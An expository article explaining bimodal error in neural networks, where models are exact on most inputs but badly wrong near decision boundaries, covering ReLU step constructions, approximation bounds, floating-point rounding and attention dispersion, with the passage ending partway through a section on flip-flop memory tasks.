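# Bimodal error in neural networks: exact on most inputs, badly wrong on a few near decision boundaries

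## The error pattern and the terms that describe it

Bimodal error is a pattern in which a neural network gives exactly the right answer on almost every input and a badly wrong answer on a few. For example, one simple addition network gets about 99% of sums right, including 045+046=0091, but for 555+446 it gives 0901 instead of 1001, an error of 100. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trace the mistake to a carry that has to pass through more than one column. The units column (5+6=11) sends a carry to the tens, and the tens digit comes out correctly as 0. But the tens column fails to send a carry to the hundreds, so the hundreds digit stays at 9 and the thousands digit at 0.

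The failing sum lies just above 1000, the point where the thousands digit changes from 0 to 1. Many failures of this type occur close to such a change. They matter most in tasks where a nearly correct answer is useless, such as arithmetic, applying rules, or choosing whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The opposite pattern is graceful degradation, in which performance falls gradually as damage, noise or difficulty increases.

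### Networks, scores and readouts

A neural network is a function made of many simple numerical operations. It uses adjustable constants, called weights, to turn one list of numbers into another. To process text, it represents each symbol as a list of numbers. In the adding network, each digit is one symbol, and the network outputs the answer one digit at a time from left to right.

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on a sample of examples. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's output is on one example. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained their one-layer adder using the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Their network finished training on five-digit sums with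 an average loss of 0.009. Very different kinds of behaviour would produce that average. The network could give every correct digit a probability of about 0.991, or it could give 998 correct digits in a thousand a probability close to 1 and the other two a probability of 0.01.

The last layer of such a network produces a score, or logit, for each candidate answer. A readout then turns the scores into one discrete answer, usually by picking the candidate with the highest score (the argmax). For instance, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains small networks that do arithmetic by moving over a grid of symbols. At each step, the network computes a score for every symbol it could write and every direction it could move, and the argmax selects one of each. Rounding to the nearest whole number is another readout.

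The margin is the distance between the network's score and the point at which its answer would change. The readout discards this information. With rounding, an output of 7.1 has a margin of 0.4, because it would have to rise to 7.5 before the answer became 8. With the argmax, the corresponding quantity is the gap between the two highest scores. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, include a margin in their definition of success on yes-or-no questions. They fix a positive number ξ and count a score of at least ξ as yes, a score of at most −ξ as no, and anything in between as no answer. They do this because a network can classify every string correctly while its scores shrink towards zero as the strings get longer.

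An answer can have a large margin and still be wrong. If the correct answer is 7, an output of exactly 8 has the largest margin possible under rounding. A readout can also shrink or enlarge an error. In the same example, rounding turns 7.49 into 7, which removes an error of 0.49, but turns 7.51 into 8, which increases the error from 0.51 to 1.

### Decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where an answer switches from one value to another. For a thermostat that should turn the heating on below 18 degrees, the input is one number and the decision boundary is the point 18. With two input numbers, the boundary would typically be a curve, and with three, a surface.

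If the correct answer switches at a temperature of 18 but the network's answer switches at 18.2, the network is right at every temperature except those from 18 up to 18.2, where it gives the opposite of the correct answer. The network's answer is never slightly wrong. This is the simplest case in which failures are both complete and close to a boundary, and a small misplacement of the switch is enough to cause it.

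Strings of symbols have no curves or surfaces between them, so the idea of a decision boundary needs a more general form. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) treat a boundary as a division of the input space into regions with different correct answers. The local boundary around an input is the set of all inputs within some chosen distance of it, together with their correct answers. This definition requires only a measure of distance, and for ordinary language they rely on expert judgment instead of a formula. For example, if a caption about two dogs is true of a photograph, changing "dogs" to "cats" is a small edit that makes it false.

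For strings of 0s and 1s there is a natural count. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-symbol changes that flip the correct answer. A string with sensitivity above zero is a boundary input, meaning that a small change to it changes the correct answer. Three functions that Kövér and colleagues study show how much tasks differ in this respect:

- MAJORITY asks whether a string holds more 1s than 0s. At odd lengths, only strings with exactly one extra 1 or one extra 0 are boundary inputs. They make up about 16% of all strings of length 101 and about 5% of those of length 1,001.
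- PARITY asks whether the number of 1s is even. Every change of a symbol flips the answer, so every string is a boundary input.
- FIRST copies the first symbol and ignores the rest. Every string is again a boundary input, but only one position in it matters.

For PARITY, then, it is true but empty to observe that a network fails near the boundary, since there is nowhere else to fail.

Addition has a similar difficulty. If a small change means replacing one digit, every addition problem is a boundary input, because any replacement changes the sum. It is more informative to look at one digit of the answer at a time and measure distance by value. The sum 555+446 is then very close to the boundary of the thousands digit, because lowering either number by 2 gives 999 and changes that digit from 1 to 0. The sum 045+046 is more than 900 away from that boundary, but it is just as close to 90, where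 the tens digit changes from 8 to 9. The network still gets this sum right, so closeness to a boundary does not by itself cause a failure.

### The same average from two different errors

For an input x, let f(x) be the network's output and y(x) the correct output. The error is |f(x) − y(x)|. The error is bimodal when its distribution over many inputs has one peak at or near zero and a second, small peak at large values.

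The two most important summaries of the error distribution are average-case error, which is the mean error over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and worst-case error, which is the largest error on any permitted input. Suppose the correct answers are whole numbers. Predictor A is off by 0.001 on every input, while predictor B is exact on 99.9% of inputs and off by 1 on the rest.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
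|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.001 | about 0.032 |
| Worst-case error | 0.001 | 1 |
| Wrong answers after rounding | none | 0.1% of inputs |

A and B have the same mean absolute error, although B's largest error is a thousand times A's. Squaring the errors before averaging helps distinguish them, because it gives large errors more weight. Rounding corrects all of A's errors but none of B's, because B's wrong outputs are already whole numbers.

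B's average error also depends on the input distribution, approaching 1 as more inputs come from the places where B fails, while A's stays at 0.001 under any distribution. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) state that, in general, the worst-case loss over single inputs equals the worst average loss over all input distributions. They argue that deductive reasoning calls for exact learning, which judges a system by whether it is correct on every permitted input, and that a good average on one distribution does not guarantee such correctness.

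Trained networks can come quite close to predictor B. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a game in which each round shows a low, neutral or high board and the task is to predict the next board's category. The correct probabilities for low, neutral and high are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if the latest non-neutral board was low and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if it was high, so the network has to remember something from earlier rounds. Over 60,000 test positions, the predictions of three networks differed from the correct probabilities by 0.0003 bits or less on average. A baseline that used only the current board differed by 0.0135 bits, at least 45 times as much.

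Tsiokos then built particular histories by hand. On these, each network's largest error was about 0.25 in total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that a prediction puts in the wrong place. The two correct answers are exactly 0.25 apart, so a network would make an error of this size by giving the wrong one. The baseline's largest error was 0.188. The networks were far better than the baseline on average but worse in the worst case, which makes sense if the baseline's predictions fall between the two answers and the networks' predictions match one or the other.

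*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers that compute many yes-or-no functions from one shared list of numbers. With many outputs, one can require either that the expected number of wrong outputs vanish or only that the chance of any wrong output vanish. The first requirement guarantees the second, but the reverse can fail because one rare draw may produce a great many errors at once. When the functions are the ANDs of all pairs of m stored features, very few of the features are active, and the thresholds sit at the midpoint, the list must be about twice as long to meet the first requirement as to meet the second.

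### A descriptive name

"Bimodal error" describes this pattern but is not an established technical term. The nearest expression in recent work is "jagged competence", which Tsiokos uses for low average error alongside failures on particular inputs. But that term does not require the failures to be large or the error distribution to have a second peak.

The name can also be confused with a different finding, in which the two peaks are made up of training runs rather than inputs to a single network. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks to add, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size, and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one accurate and one poor. These clusters are based on each network's average accuracy, so a run in the accurate cluster could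 still fail badly on a few sums with little effect on its average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the result to a single training run, during which a capability can appear abruptly at a random time.

Exact-match scoring marks each answer right or wrong, so it splits inputs into two groups for any imperfect network, whatever the size of its errors. To check that scoring had not created their clusters of runs, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any symbol of the answer, and the clusters remained. For language models answering multiple-choice questions, they also used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far an observed distribution departs from the best-fitting one with a single peak. Likewise, a second peak in a network's errors over inputs is informative only if the measure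 could have recorded smaller errors and did not.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that the network's errors are large. A readout that outputs whole numbers guarantees part of this, since any wrong answer is off by at least 1. The claim is therefore informative only where a smaller error was possible, as with 555+446, where the network missed by 100 but could have missed by 1. Finding errors of every size, with larger ones steadily rarer, would count against the claim.

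The second claim is that failures lie near decision boundaries. Testing it requires comparing the share of failures near a boundary with the share of all inputs near one. In Tsiokos's game, a sum on each board, counted in twelfths, determines the board's category, with cutoffs between 12 and 13 and between 23 and 24. Boards with sums of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25 make up 3.8% of the 24,435 possible boards. In a later group of three networks, Tsiokos looked for boards whose predictions matched the wrong category. The networks misread 58, 328 and 87 boards, of which 57, 289 and 87 had sums in those ranges. The rest had sums of 9 or 10.

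This strongly supports the claim within one small task, but it covers only errors about the current board. Tsiokos also examined 162 selected histories from the same round of experiments, and 42 of them exceeded the permitted error. Twenty of those coincided with a misread of the current board and three with a fault in the memory carried between rounds. The other 19 have no known explanation.

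## Why a continuous network errs at a jump and is exact away from it

In Tsiokos's board game, nearly all the boards that the networks misread lay next to a cutoff. One possible reason applies to almost any network. The correct answer in such tasks jumps from one value to another, but the scores that a standard network computes before its readout are a continuous function of its input. These scores cannot jump, so they have to pass through the values in between, and an input where they do so gets a score that fits neither answer.

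### A step made from two units

The simplest jump is the step function H(x), which is 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave other numbers unchanged, so that ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Two of these units are enough to build a near-copy of the step. Choose a small positive number ε and let

S(x) = ReLU(x/ε) − ReLU(x/ε − 1).

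There are three cases:

- If x is 0 or less, both terms are 0, so S(x) = 0.
- If x is between 0 and ε, the first term is x/ε and the second is still 0, so S(x) = x/ε, a straight line that rises from 0 to 1.
- If x is ε or more, S(x) = x/ε − (x/ε − 1) = 1.

S therefore equals the step exactly everywhere outside its transition band, the interval from 0 to ε. Beyond ε, the second unit cancels all further growth of the first. Inside the band, S falls short of the correct value by 1 − x/ε, which shrinks from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = ε.

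Networks with smooth units behave almost the same way. For example, (1 + tanh(x/ε))/2 never reaches 0 or 1, but its error at distance t from the jump is less than e^(−2t/ε). At t = 5ε, the error is below 0.00005, and a readout such as rounding removes it.

### Small on average, large at the jump

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 that contains the band. The L^p error is the p-th root of the average, over all inputs, of the absolute error raised to the power p. It is the mean absolute error when p = 1 and the root-mean-square error when p = 2. The worst-case error is also called the sup-norm error.

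The error of S is at most 1 and is nonzero only on a fraction ε of the inputs, so the average of its p-th powers is at most ε and the L^p error is at most ε^(1/p). The exact L^p error is (ε/(p + 1))^(1/p). For ε = 0.001, this gives 0.0005 for p = 1, about 0.018 for p = 2 and about 0.39 for p = 10. For any fixed p, the L^p error goes to 0 as ε does, while the sup-norm error stays at 1.

Another continuous function could at best halve the worst-case error. Suppose that a continuous function g stays within e of the step everywhere. Just to the left of 0 the step is 0, so g is at most e there, and by continuity g(0) is also at most e. But the step at 0 is 1, so g(0) must be at least 1 − e. Both can hold only if e is at least 1/2. By the same argument, any continuous approximation to a jump has a worst-case error of at least half the jump's height. Moving S to the left by ε/2 achieves this minimum,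 since its value at the jump is then 1/2.

### The width of the band

The steepest slope of a function limits how narrow its transition band can be. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. If g is 0 at x and 1 at y, then 1 ≤ L|x − y|, so the two points are at least 1/L apart. For a jump of height h, the band is at least h/L wide. S has a slope of 1/ε and a band of width ε, so the band is as narrow as the slope allows.

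The slope depends on the weights. A ReLU never has a slope above 1, so the slope along a chain of units is at most the product of the weights along the chain. A slope of a million requires one weight of a million, or six layers with a weight of 10 each. For a network of fixed size, small weights therefore keep the band wide.

### What the readout changes

Suppose a readout then returns 1 if S(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. S reaches 1/2 at x = ε/2, so the final answer is right everywhere except from 0 up to ε/2, where it is 0 instead of 1.

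The readout produces the second peak in the error distribution. Before the readout, errors inside the band are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of all errors has a tall peak at zero and a low, flat tail. After the readout, the error is 0 in one half of the band and 1 in the other. The mean absolute error is ε/2 both before and after the readout.

The remaining mistakes come from the position of the band. If S moves left by ε/2, so that it passes 1/2 exactly at the jump, the final answer is right for every x. With a hard threshold as the readout, continuity therefore does not by itself force a wrong final answer, but it does shrink the margin to zero at the boundary, where a slight misplacement of the band or a slight disturbance is enough to flip the answer. Networks also usually have no readout between layers, so a value such as 0.4 reaches the later layers unrounded. The same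 happens when soft selection blends two items.

### The trifling region

The same band appears in proofs of how closely a network of a given size can match a continuous function f. One common strategy divides the input space into small cubes and constructs a network whose output is constant on each cube. This is accurate if f changes little within a cube. But the output would have to jump between neighbouring cubes, which a ReLU network cannot do. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *Deep Network Approximation Characterized by Number of Neurons*, therefore require constant values only outside a "trifling region" of thin strips along the faces of the cubes.

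If there are K cubes along each side of a d-dimensional unit cube, the trifling region contains every point with at least one coordinate between k/K − δ and k/K, for some k from 1 to K − 1. Its volume is at most Kdδ. The width δ can be any positive number up to 1/(3K). By the slope argument, a smaller δ requires larger weights, but it does not require a larger network.

The error inside the strips can be large. The network first computes the index of the cube containing the input and then looks up the value for that index. In a strip, the computed index is a fraction, but the lookup is reliable only for whole numbers. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, guarantee only that the output there stays within a fixed bound, which allows errors comparable to the largest values of f.

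The L^p error can still be made small by choosing δ so small that the strips hardly affect the average. This makes the errors in the strips rarer but does not reduce their size. Let ω_f(r) be the most that f can change between two points at a distance of at most r. Outside the strips, the error is at most 130√d · ω_f(r), where r depends on the size of the network. Including the strips raises the constant only from 130 to 131.

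If f is continuous, it is also possible to repair the strips. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, developed a technique that turns accuracy outside a small region into accuracy everywhere. With one input number, it works as follows:

1. Evaluate the network at x − δ, x and x + δ. Because the strips are so thin and far apart, at most one of these points lies in a strip.
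2. The other two outputs are each within some small error e of f at their own points. Since these points are at most δ from x, both outputs are within e + ω_f(δ) of f(x).
3. Take the middle one of the three outputs. It cannot lie outside a range that contains two of them, so it is also within e + ω_f(δ) of f(x).

Repeating this for each of d coordinates gives an error of at most e + d · ω_f(δ) on every input. The new network is a little over 3^d times as wide and has 2d more layers.

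This repair depends on ω_f(δ) going to zero as δ does. If f has a jump of height 1, ω_f(δ) is at least 1 for every δ, so the guarantee is useless. For example, suppose the repair is applied to the two-unit step S with δ = ε. For an x inside the band, S(x − ε) is 0 and S(x + ε) is 1, so the middle value is S(x) and the repair leaves the error unchanged. S is correct at both x − ε and x + ε, but these points lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

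### Boundaries with a shape

With two or more inputs, a boundary usually has a shape as well as a position. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2017) treats a classifier, such as one that predicts whether a material breaks under given forces, as a function that is constant on regions with smooth boundaries. The paper constructs ReLU networks with a root-mean-square error of ε and about ε^(−2(d−1)/β) weights, where d is the number of inputs and β measures the smoothness of the boundaries. For two inputs and β = 2, halving the error takes twice as many weights.

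If the correct values are 0 and 1, this error also limits the share of wrong answers after a threshold at 1/2. Each wrong answer has an error of at least 1/2 before the threshold, and so a squared error of at least 1/4. The share of wrong answers is therefore at most 4e². For example, an error of 0.01 leaves at most 0.04% of inputs wrong. Petersen and Voigtlaender point out that a similar result in the sup norm is impossible for functions with jumps, because ReLU networks are continuous.

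Allowing the units themselves to jump does not solve the problem. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) studies how well networks of Heaviside units, which output only 0 or 1, can approximate monotone functions, which never decrease when an input increases. For two or more inputs, the paper gives a single monotone function with values 0 and 1 for which every Heaviside network, whatever its size, has a sup-norm error of at least 1/2.

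With two inputs, this function is 1 at points of the unit square within distance 1 of the corner (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere in the square. A Heaviside network divides the square into finitely many polygons and is constant on each. If its error were below 1/2 everywhere, its output would be above 1/2 on one side of the circular arc and below 1/2 on the other, so the polygons' edges would have to cover the whole arc. But a straight edge meets a circular arc in at most two points, so finitely many edges cannot cover it, and the error must be at least 1/2 somewhere. Achour and colleagues note that a similar result holds for networks of piecewise linear units such as ReLUs.

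If ten equal straight lines replace the arc, with their endpoints on it, about 0.32% of the square gets the answer 0 instead of 1. With a hundred lines, the share falls to about 0.003%, but each of those answers is still completely wrong.

Larger networks can therefore make the L^p error small, but the number of weights needed depends on p. For monotone functions of two inputs, Achour and colleagues show that the error of the best Heaviside network with W weights falls roughly like W^(−1/2) for p = 1 and like W^(−1/10) for p = 10. Halving the error takes about four times as many weights for p = 1 and about a thousand times as many for p = 10.

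They find no such dependence on p for continuous functions with a fixed limit on their roughness. When ReLU networks approximate these functions, a small L^p error is about as hard to achieve as a small sup-norm error. This suggests that the large difference between average and worst-case error comes from jumps, not from approximation by networks in general.

### Finding the jump from examples

All of these constructions assume that the boundary's position is known. A network in training has to infer that position from examples, and examples on either side of a jump do not determine exactly where between them the jump lies.

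In *SUPN*, Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025) tested this with a function of one variable that jumps five times between the values 0, 1, 2 and 4. They fitted it with ordinary deep networks, two other network designs and polynomials, using 2,000 training points between −1 and 1, then measured the error at 17,001 evenly spaced test points. Near the jump at −0.375, about twelve test points lie between neighboring training points. For functions with jumps, larger models could reach a lower root-mean-square error, but the largest error remained high for all the methods.

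One deep network fitted the training points around this jump perfectly and still had a largest error of 4. That is the full height of the jump, from 0 to 4, while the smallest possible largest error for a continuous function is 2. The network's output switched between the correct two training points, but in the wrong place. More training points would narrow the gap in which the switch could be misplaced, but an input between the true switch and the network's switch would still get an error of nearly 4.

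Morrow and colleagues found a second kind of error. Fitted networks often had narrow spikes next to the jumps, between training points, where the training loss does not penalise them. The researchers suggest that a network needs extreme internal functions to change value between two neighbouring training points, and that these functions can overshoot. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly affect the root-mean-square error.

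When they fitted a strongly oscillating but continuous function in the same way, the spikes did not appear, and the training and test errors were nearly the same. The detailed comparison covers only these two functions of one variable, but because the methods were the same for both, it is good evidence that the jumps caused the spikes.

### Inputs that keep their distance

All of the errors that continuity makes unavoidable occur at inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary. Many tasks have no such inputs. When a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the thousands digit of a + b is exactly

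ReLU(a + b − 999) − ReLU(a + b − 1000).

This formula is the two-unit step with ε = 1 and its band between 999 and 1000. No sum of whole numbers falls strictly between them, so the formula is right for all million pairs. For 555+446 it gives 2 − 1 = 1. The addition network that Quirke and colleagues studied got this digit wrong, but continuity did not make that error unavoidable. But that network receives the digits as separate symbols, so it first has to combine them into a quantity it can use in place of a + b.

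The same reasoning works for any task with two answers. Let A be the set of permitted inputs whose correct answer is 0 and B the set whose correct answer is 1. Suppose that every input in A is at least a distance γ from every input in B. Then the function

g(x) = min(1, (distance from x to A)/γ)

is continuous, has a slope of at most 1/γ and gives the correct answer on every permitted input. It takes intermediate values only in the gap between A and B, where there are no permitted inputs.

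Real networks can also do this for any finite set of inputs. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, prove that, under mild conditions, ReLU networks using the rounded arithmetic of actual computers can reproduce any table of n input-output pairs with a number of parameters proportional to n. Memorising the million sums above in this way would take on the order of a million parameters, whereas the formula for the thousands digit takes two units.

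When the inputs are discrete, a network can therefore be right even next to a boundary, provided the gap between the inputs on either side is large enough given the network's slope and the noise. If a readout with a threshold at 1/2 needs a margin of m on both sides, the score must rise by at least 2m across the gap, so the slope times the gap must be at least 2m. If noise can shift the score by up to s, m must be larger than s. In the thousands-digit formula, the slope and the gap are both 1, so the answer stays right as long as noise shifts the score by less than 1/2.

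A steeper slope helps against noise that enters after the step, but not against noise in the input. If noise can move each input by γ/2 or more, an input from A and an input from B can end up at the same point, where no function can separate them. A steep step also amplifies noise that enters earlier in the network, in proportion to the step's slope.

The gap also depends on how the input represents the problem. If the formula used sums of n-digit numbers divided by 10^n, the gap between neighbouring sums would be 10^(−n), and the slope would have to grow tenfold with each extra digit. Long carries are an example of this shrinking gap.

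### Rounding can break an exact step

Even a step that is exact in real arithmetic can fail on a computer. Most networks use floating-point numbers, which have a sign, a power of two and a fixed number of binary digits. The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store. Park and colleagues give the example of (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which equals 1 in real arithmetic. If δ is very small, the computer rounds 1 + δ to 1, and the result is 0.

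The two-unit step has the same weakness. To the right of the band, it subtracts x/ε − 1 from x/ε. If x/ε is large enough, x/ε − 1 rounds to x/ε, and the computed S(x) is 0 instead of 1.

In bfloat16, a format common in machine learning, the representable numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. If x/ε is 600, subtracting 1 gives 599, which rounds back to 600, and the step returns 0. Between 256 and 512, the numbers are 2 apart, so subtracting 1 gives a value exactly halfway between two of them. Such ties usually round to the number whose last stored binary digit is 0, so the step returns 2 when x/ε is 258 and 0 when it is 260.

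The following limits apply when the computer stores every intermediate result in the given format:

| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | S is exact up to x/ε = | Narrowest safe band for inputs up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 256 | 0.0039 |
| 16-bit half precision | 10 | 2,048 | 0.00049 |
| 32-bit single precision | 23 | about 17 million | 0.00000006 |
| 64-bit double precision | 52 | about 9 × 10^15 | about 10^(−16) |

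These failures occur far from the boundary, and narrowing the band to make errors rarer makes these failures more common. With ε = 0.001 in bfloat16, the band ends at 0.001, but the step returns 0 or 2 instead of 1 for every input above about 0.26, so it is wrong on about three quarters of the inputs between 0 and 1. Thresholding the output at 1/2 would turn each 2 into the correct 1, but about 60% of the inputs between 0 and 1 would still give wrong answers.

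The problem lies in the formula, not the function it computes. In real arithmetic, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x/ε)) equals S(x) for every x. To the right of the band, 1 − ReLU(x/ε) is zero or negative, so the outer ReLU returns 0 and the result is exactly 1, however large x/ε is. This version never subtracts one large number from another. It also uses two units, but it needs a second layer because one unit takes the other's output as input.

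## How attention selects the wrong item when candidates are many or close

Many computations need one item from a list, such as the digit in a certain column or the latest value of a variable. Networks that process text usually find it with attention, which scores every candidate and then blends them all, giving more weight to higher scores. The blend is a continuous function of the scores, so it has a transition band wherever the highest-scoring candidate changes. Its accuracy also depends on the number of candidates, a weakness that a step in one variable doesn't have.

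### From scores to weights

Attention is the central component of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In an attention layer, each item i has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The position that needs the information has a third list, the query. The layer then calculates its output in three steps:

1. The score s_i of item i is the dot product of the query and the item's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries).
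2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights. The weight of item i is e^(s_i/T) divided by the sum of e^(s_j/T) over all items j, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its item's weight.

T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring item, which is called hard selection. At any temperature above zero, selection is soft, meaning every candidate gets some weight.

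Suppose that one candidate's score exceeds the scores of n equal rivals by a margin Δ. Relative to the best candidate, each rival counts for e^(−Δ/T), so the weight of the best candidate is

w = 1/(1 + n·e^(−Δ/T)).

With Δ/T = 5, each rival gets 0.0067 times the best candidate's weight. Sixteen rivals together get 0.11 times that weight, which leaves the best candidate with a weight of 0.90. A thousand rivals together get 6.7 times the best candidate's weight, which drops to 0.13 even though its score is still the highest by the same margin. Keeping its weight at 0.9 against a thousand rivals would require a Δ/T of about 9.1, plus another 2.3 for every tenfold increase in n.

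Whether a low weight on the best candidate causes a wrong answer depends on the values of the other candidates. Suppose each value is a single bit, the best candidate holds a 1, and a readout rounds the weighted average of the values. With sixteen other candidates, the average is at least 0.90, so the answer is right whatever they hold. With a thousand, the average is 0.13 plus 0.87 times the share of them that hold a 1, so the answer is wrong if at most 425 of them do. This happens about once in a million inputs if their bits are random, but every time if they all hold a 0. One attention step can therefore produce bimodal error, and a random test of ordinary size would miss it.

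### Dispersion

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this loss of weight "dispersion". They show that if the scores of n items all lie within a range of width δ, every weight is between e^(−δ/T)/n and e^(δ/T)/n, so all the weights shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

Their main theorem extends this to whole transformers. If the input symbols come from a finite vocabulary and all the layers are continuous, then for any temperature above zero and any ε > 0, there is an input length at which every weight in an attention head is below ε. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The proof shows that the scores have the same bounds at every input length, so the first result applies. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of starting points, and continuous layers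 map closed, bounded sets to closed, bounded sets. Attention takes averages, which cannot leave the range of the values averaged.

How soon this matters depends on δ, the spread of the scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code. The average spread across heads was 5.7 and the largest was 14.8. At a temperature of 1, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token among 4,000 a weight of at most about 0.07. A head with a spread of 14.8 could give one token nearly all the weight, and could still give one token half the weight if there were more than two million. The theorem shows that heads eventually disperse, but not that the heads that matter for a task do so at the input lengths people use.

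To observe the effect on answers, the researchers used a task called maximum retrieval. Each item has a class, of which there are ten, and a priority between 0 and 1, and the network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. A network with one attention head trained on sets of at most 16 items and then had to handle larger ones:

| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
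|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

Random guessing would get about 10%. Larger sets contain more candidates, and their priorities are also closer together because they still lie between 0 and 1. The average gap between the two highest priorities is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.0002 with 4,096. These accuracies alone do not show whether the number of candidates or their closeness caused the decline.

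### Search among ten thousand documents

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found dispersion in a language model that searches documents. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read 256 documents and a query and output the code number of the relevant document. On a standard search benchmark, it was right for 95.8% of queries with 500 documents but 0.2% with 10,000.

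They then examined the layer where the model determines the first digit of its answer. Between these two sizes, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the overall size of the output fell by only about 36%. Later layers therefore still received a fairly strong signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in this layer gave the relevant document the highest score for 33% of queries, yet the model output the right code for only 19%, so some of the information in the scores did not reach the answer. With 10,000 documents, most of that information was missing from the scores too.

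Dispersion does not explain the whole decline. Gollapudi and colleagues also used the same base model to train a conventional search system, which compares the query with each document separately. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, so the larger collections were much harder even without blending. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, but this is weak evidence of dispersion in Gemini because the conventional system declined almost as much.

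One remedy is to multiply the scores by s·ln N, where N is the number of documents and s is an adjustable constant. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/(s·ln N), and it changes the weight of the best candidate to about

1/(1 + N^(1−sΔ)).

If sΔ is greater than 1, this weight no longer shrinks as N grows. In the experiment, the change raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, but the relevant document still received only about 2% of the weight in the layer studied.

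Another remedy is to have the model keep only the 256 documents with the highest scores at an intermediate layer. This brought the number of competing documents back to what it had been in training, and accuracy rose to 18.8%. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that a softmax over a fixed number of preselected scores does not disperse. But when several heads have to share a shortlist, existing methods often merge their scores with a softmax before choosing it, and the paper proves that this merging step does disperse.

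### Weights of exactly zero

Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can give weak candidates zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of functions called α-entmax. For α = 1.5, an item with score s_i gets weight (s_i/2 − τ)² if s_i/2 is above the threshold τ, and zero otherwise, with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. If the best candidate's score is at least 2 higher than every rival's, it gets a weight of exactly 1, however many rivals there are.

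They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. One task was associative recall, in which the network must return the values stored under given keys:

| Attention method | 4 times the training length | 256 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100.0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Only the 32 highest scores | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Entmax, fixed scale | 100.0% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
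| Entmax, learned scale | 100.0% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

The last method multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the length and content of the input, with separate settings for each head. Comparing it with the two rows above shows that discarding competing items is not enough. The range of the scores tends to widen as sequences get longer, and a fixed cutoff can start to exclude items the network needs.

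The benefit also depended on the task. With the learned scale, entmax sorted 79.7% of sequences correctly at four times the training length, while softmax sorted none correctly. At eight times the training length, every method scored zero. In maximum retrieval, entmax with the learned scale was right on a little over 60% of sets of 4,096 items.

### A memory of one bit

The longer or larger inputs in these tests differ visibly from the training data, but an earlier experiment produced selection errors without changing the length. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) reduced the problem to remembering one bit. A sequence consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" (w) stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" (i) leaves the stored bit unchanged, and "read" (r) must be followed by the stored bit. After w 1 i 0 w 0 i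 1 r, for example, the correct next symbol is 0.

The training sequences had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. Apart from the fixed first write and last read, 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. The main network was a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters. The researchers then tested it on two kinds of sequence that were possible but rare in training:

- Sparse sequences had 98% ignores, so a read could be very far from the write it depended on.
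- Dense sequences had only 10% ignores, so many outdated writes competed with the latest one.

Late in a training sequence, the chance that the 100 instructions before a read contain no write is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. In the sparse test, that chance is more than a third.

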